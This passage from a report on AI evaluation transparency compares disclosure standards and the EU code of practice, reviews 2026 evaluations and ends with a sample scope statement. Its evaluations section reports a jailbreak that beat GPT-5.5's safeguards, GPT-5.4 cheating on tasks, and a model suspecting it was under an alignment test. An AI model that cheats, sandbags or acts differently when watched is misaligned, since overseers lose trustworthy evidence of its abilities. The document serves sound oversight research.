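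However, the standard has a large gap because none of its criteria requires developers to disclose which evaluations they left out. Most of its criteria apply to each evaluation separately, so a company could report its biology tests perfectly without mentioning that it had run no chemistry tests. McCaslin and colleagues also adapted or removed criteria that experts considered too sensitive, and they tried not to add much work for companies. This probably makes companies more willing to use the standard, but it also means the standard requires little that they would strongly object to publishing.

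A badly designed test can satisfy every criterion and score highly if the developer describes it clearly enough for readers to see its flaws. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to decide whether a model is safe.

### AEF-1 and other guidance for evaluators

AEF-1 is a standard for the conditions under which outside evaluators work, which its full title calls "minimum operating conditions". According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), it comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, SecureBio, RAND and Transluce, and the European AI Office has endorsed its key provisions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites version 1, updated on 4 December 2025.

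STREAM helps a developer decide what to publish. AEF-1 applies earlier, when an evaluator and a developer negotiate terms. An evaluator who mentions AEF-1 in a report should therefore list any condition the developer did not meet. Otherwise readers may assume the evaluator had the independence and access that the standard is meant to secure.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to begin with the claim they are testing. The claim might be about how capable a model can be, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with another model, and each calls for a different set-up. OpenAI also wants evaluators to report how they checked for problems that distort scores, such as a model that cheats, refuses to answer or deliberately does badly.

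| What a reader needs | STREAM, version 1 | OpenAI's guidance, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | Exact version and active safeguards | Model, settings, tools and safeguards |
| Methods and effort | Prompting methods and number of runs | Methods, attempts, time and cost |
| Relation to the real danger | Reasons why the test is suitable, and its major limits | How closely the test matches the claim |
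| Evaluator's access level | No criterion | Not listed |
| Tests left out, and why | Only questions dropped from a benchmark | Not listed |
| Who could change the text | No criterion | Not listed |
| Details withheld | An independent party should vouch for them | Allowed for security or confidentiality |

In its list, OpenAI covers the technical set-up well but does not ask evaluators to disclose limits that the developer imposed. It also leaves open how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour, so its advice is least complete for deception and sabotage.

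Governments' advice is more direct about omissions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to specify what they cover and to "acknowledge any excluded aspects" before they start. The network has ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union. Its guidance lists six kinds of evaluation that it doesn't cover, including red teaming, tests of agents and studies of whether AI helps people do dangerous things. These are some of the tests that laws and contracts obstruct most, so the guidance will be least useful to evaluators who have the most exclusions to report.

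None of these documents quickly shows readers how much the evaluators took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for this purpose. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. The two highest levels aren't feasible yet. Stating the level would be useful alongside a list of exclusions but couldn't replace one, because auditors might check a company's claims thoroughly and still be barred from a whole class of tests.

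### Model reports under the EU code

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice agree to send the European AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. In some respects, these reports contain more about scope than any of the standards above require. The developer describes the versions it will release and how their safeguards differ. It explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that explanation outdated. It also describes the access and other resources its own testers and outside evaluators had.

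For each relevant evaluation, the developer includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection prevents the developer from choosing flattering examples. If no outside evaluator took part, the developer must justify this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the code also requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. External validity means that test results also hold in real conditions, which is in doubt when evaluators had to use a substitute.

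The public sees much less than the AI Office. A signatory publishes only a summary of its model report, and only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. A company that builds a product on the model can request documentation and should normally get it within 14 days, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This documentation is covered by the code's separate chapter on transparency and does not include the model report.

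Under the code, a developer doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators or publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must not create materially different risks. It must also score no higher than the earlier model on suitable quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and have no known difference that could reasonably increase the risk.

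The exemption is sensible for a smaller or cheaper version of a well-tested model, since a full evaluation would take up scarce testers' time and probably find nothing new. But any gap in the first evaluation carries over to the second model. If a developer never tested how copies of its first model behave in groups, the second model could score slightly lower on every benchmark while its copies cooperated more readily in an attack, and neither report would contain evidence of this. A developer that relies on the exemption should therefore publish a list of the tests the earlier model did not undergo.

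### Studies of what developers disclose

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each contained useful details that the others lacked. All three were relatively weak on sample questions and on the exact conditions under which the developers prompted their models. The companies wrote the reports before STREAM existed, so the study shows what they chose to disclose without it. It can't show whether their reports have improved since, and three reports from leading developers are a poor guide to the rest of the industry.

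A larger study examined the promises companies make before testing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published their reasoning and supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores so that others could check them.

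Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

Most companies scored close to zero on the criterion most relevant to scope, which is whether they commit to looking for risks they haven't already identified. Their policies concentrate on known categories, such as hacking and biological weapons, so a developer may never have to explain why it didn't test for a danger outside them. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. When a company drops a test from its policy without recording the change, readers of its next system card may not notice that anything is missing.

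These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. One of them, Siméon Campos, led the work on the risk management scheme from which they took their criteria, and a different scheme might have produced different scores. The low scores for finding unknown risks are still believable, because Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks also neglect unforeseen dangers.

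### Five evaluations from 2026

Some evaluations published in 2026 show how much one detail about scope can change what a result means. OpenAI describes the first four in its guidance. In the table, tokens are the word fragments a model processes. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person.

| Evaluation | What the evaluators disclosed | How it changes the result |
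|---|---|---|
| AISI, attacks on practice networks | Performance rose by up to 59% as the budget grew from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and was still rising | The score is a minimum, since a bigger budget might raise it further |
| AISI, GPT-5.5's safeguards | OpenAI supplied the malicious requests, and the testers built their own attack software | One jailbreak worked on all these requests, but other requests remain untested |
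| METR, GPT-5.4's time horizon | Reviewers found that the model had cheated on some tasks | The estimate falls from about 13 hours to about 6 |
| Apollo Research, deliberate failure by GPT-5.5 | In 52% of samples, the model's reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment | Its near-perfect answers are less reassuring |
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face break-in | Six days on site, no access to the main model, and OpenAI's right to redact | The account rests on transcripts, and readers know who could remove text |

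OpenAI chose the malicious requests used to test GPT-5.5's safeguards. That still matters, but less so because the safeguards failed. A jailbreak that works on those requests is a serious weakness whatever else AISI might have asked. If the safeguards had blocked every request, readers would have had good reason to ask what was not on the list.

How much Apollo could learn from its test of GPT-5.5 depended on its level of access. The researchers told the model that high scores might lead its developer to remove abilities or block its release, then checked whether it did badly on purpose. It did not, and scored between 99.6 and 100 per cent. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have reported an unqualified pass. Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, which showed that the model often suspected what the researchers were testing. Evaluators who run this test with access only to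 the answers should therefore state in their scope that they could not check for such suspicion.

METR and Redwood gave the fullest account of limits that a developer had imposed. OpenAI lost some credibility with readers as a result, because they could see how much control it had. A developer that grants less access under a secret contract may look better, which is a good reason to expect the same disclosures from everyone.

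System cards raise a further problem because the company that writes them also sets the limits on the evaluation. It can leave out what it refused to allow without needing an outsider's agreement. When a developer summarises an outside evaluation in its system card, readers should check whether the evaluator has published a separate account and whether the two describe the same scope.

### When a scope statement could help an attacker

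A full list of untested dangers could help someone who wants to cause harm. If a developer admits that nobody has tested its weapons filter in a certain language, an attacker knows which language to try. For classified subjects, the list itself may be secret, because describing the nuclear questions that evaluators were forbidden to ask would show which details matter. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* supports openness about the purpose of an evaluation and the contexts to which its results apply. But it would let evaluators withhold sensitive test questions and attack methods, according to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute. Withholding the questions also keeps them out of future models' training data.

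How much an attacker gains from being told about a gap in testing depends on how hard the gap is to find without help. Suppose a chatbot works in 52 languages and its developer has tested the filter in 40 of them. An attacker who tries languages at random, without repeating any, will reach an untested one after about four attempts on average. Publishing the names of the other 12 would save about three attempts, and the filter may work in all 12. Keeping the list secret therefore protects very little, and customers who speak those languages would benefit from knowing that the filter is untested in them.

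Suppose the gap is one obscure technique among 1,000 that an attacker might try. He would need about 500 attempts on average to find it, and the company might suspend his account long before then. It is then reasonable for the evaluators to withhold the technique's name, provided they disclose that a gap exists.

The simplest remedy is to name the category of omitted tests and leave out their details. "We did not test some cyber abilities" is too vague to be of much use, but evaluators can say much more without helping an attacker. They could state that they omitted 15 of 120 planned tests, 12 because of a contract and three for lack of time, and that two of the 15 concerned harms that could kill people. Readers could then roughly estimate coverage without knowing what the tests were.

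Evaluators can treat individual test questions similarly. STREAM includes an invented biology question with the germ and the laboratory steps blacked out. Readers can still see what kind of task it is, roughly how much text is missing from the answer, and that the question is about average in difficulty for the test. That is enough to judge whether the test is demanding, but only an expert who sees the original could judge whether it is correct.

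Under STREAM, a developer may omit sensitive details from its report if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that party. A statement that only confirms receipt of the details tells readers almost nothing. It is far more useful if it says that the party read the full text and that the missing passages would not change the conclusions. METR and Redwood made this kind of statement about their Hugging Face report, but it was not independent because they had written the report themselves.

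Charnock and colleagues would leave this judgement to the evaluators, who know the evidence best. A separate reviewer could more easily notice if the evaluators had become too close to the developer. For classified material, the reviewer would need a security clearance, and the public would have to trust the institution behind the verdict. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. These readers can act on the details, but board members may lack the expertise to see that an important test is missing.

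Evaluators could also delay publishing the details of a gap that the developer can fix. They could describe it in general terms at first and give the details once the developer has tested and repaired the filter, much as security researchers do with software flaws. Delay doesn't work for a test that the law forbids, because the gap will remain until the law changes. But such a ban is usually public, so evaluators reveal little by citing it.

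In most cases evaluators should state the category and number of missing tests, give the reasons, and have a separate reviewer check anything they withhold. The details can stay secret, but readers need to know that something is missing. Governments have not agreed on a common format. The UK AI Security Institute reported that when members of the international network discussed reporting, they left open what evaluators should share and how flexible a template should be.

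### A model scope statement

A scope statement can be short enough to fit on the first page of a report. Suppose a nonprofit has tested Penny, the bank's chatbot, and a second nonprofit has checked its redactions. The statement might read:

> **Scope of the evaluation of Penny, 2–27 March 2026.** Two testers examined version 4.2 of Penny with its memory and fraud filter switched on, and a copy with the filter off. They saw its replies and reasoning, but not its weights or the bank's internal records. Over 20 business days they held 1,500 conversations in English and Spanish, half with plain requests for help with fraud and half with attempts to get around the filter. The contract prohibited tests with live payments because they would have moved customers' money, so the testers made 200 practice payments between invented accounts, on a system without the bank's live payment checks. They had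 no legal basis for using real customers' records, so they used invented ones, which were simpler. The bank allowed tests in Polish and Urdu, which 6 per cent of customers use, but the testers could not afford them and used no substitute. The bank could remove security details from the report but could not block publication. After reading a draft, it corrected two factual errors and removed the description of one fraud technique because it has not yet fixed the weakness. A reviewer from another nonprofit, whom the bank did not pay, read the full text and found that the missing description does not affect the conclusions. The results apply only to version 4.2 and will be out of date if the bank changes the model, the filter or Penny's tools. They do not show how often Penny makes harmful mistakes with live payments, or how it behaves in Polish or Urdu.
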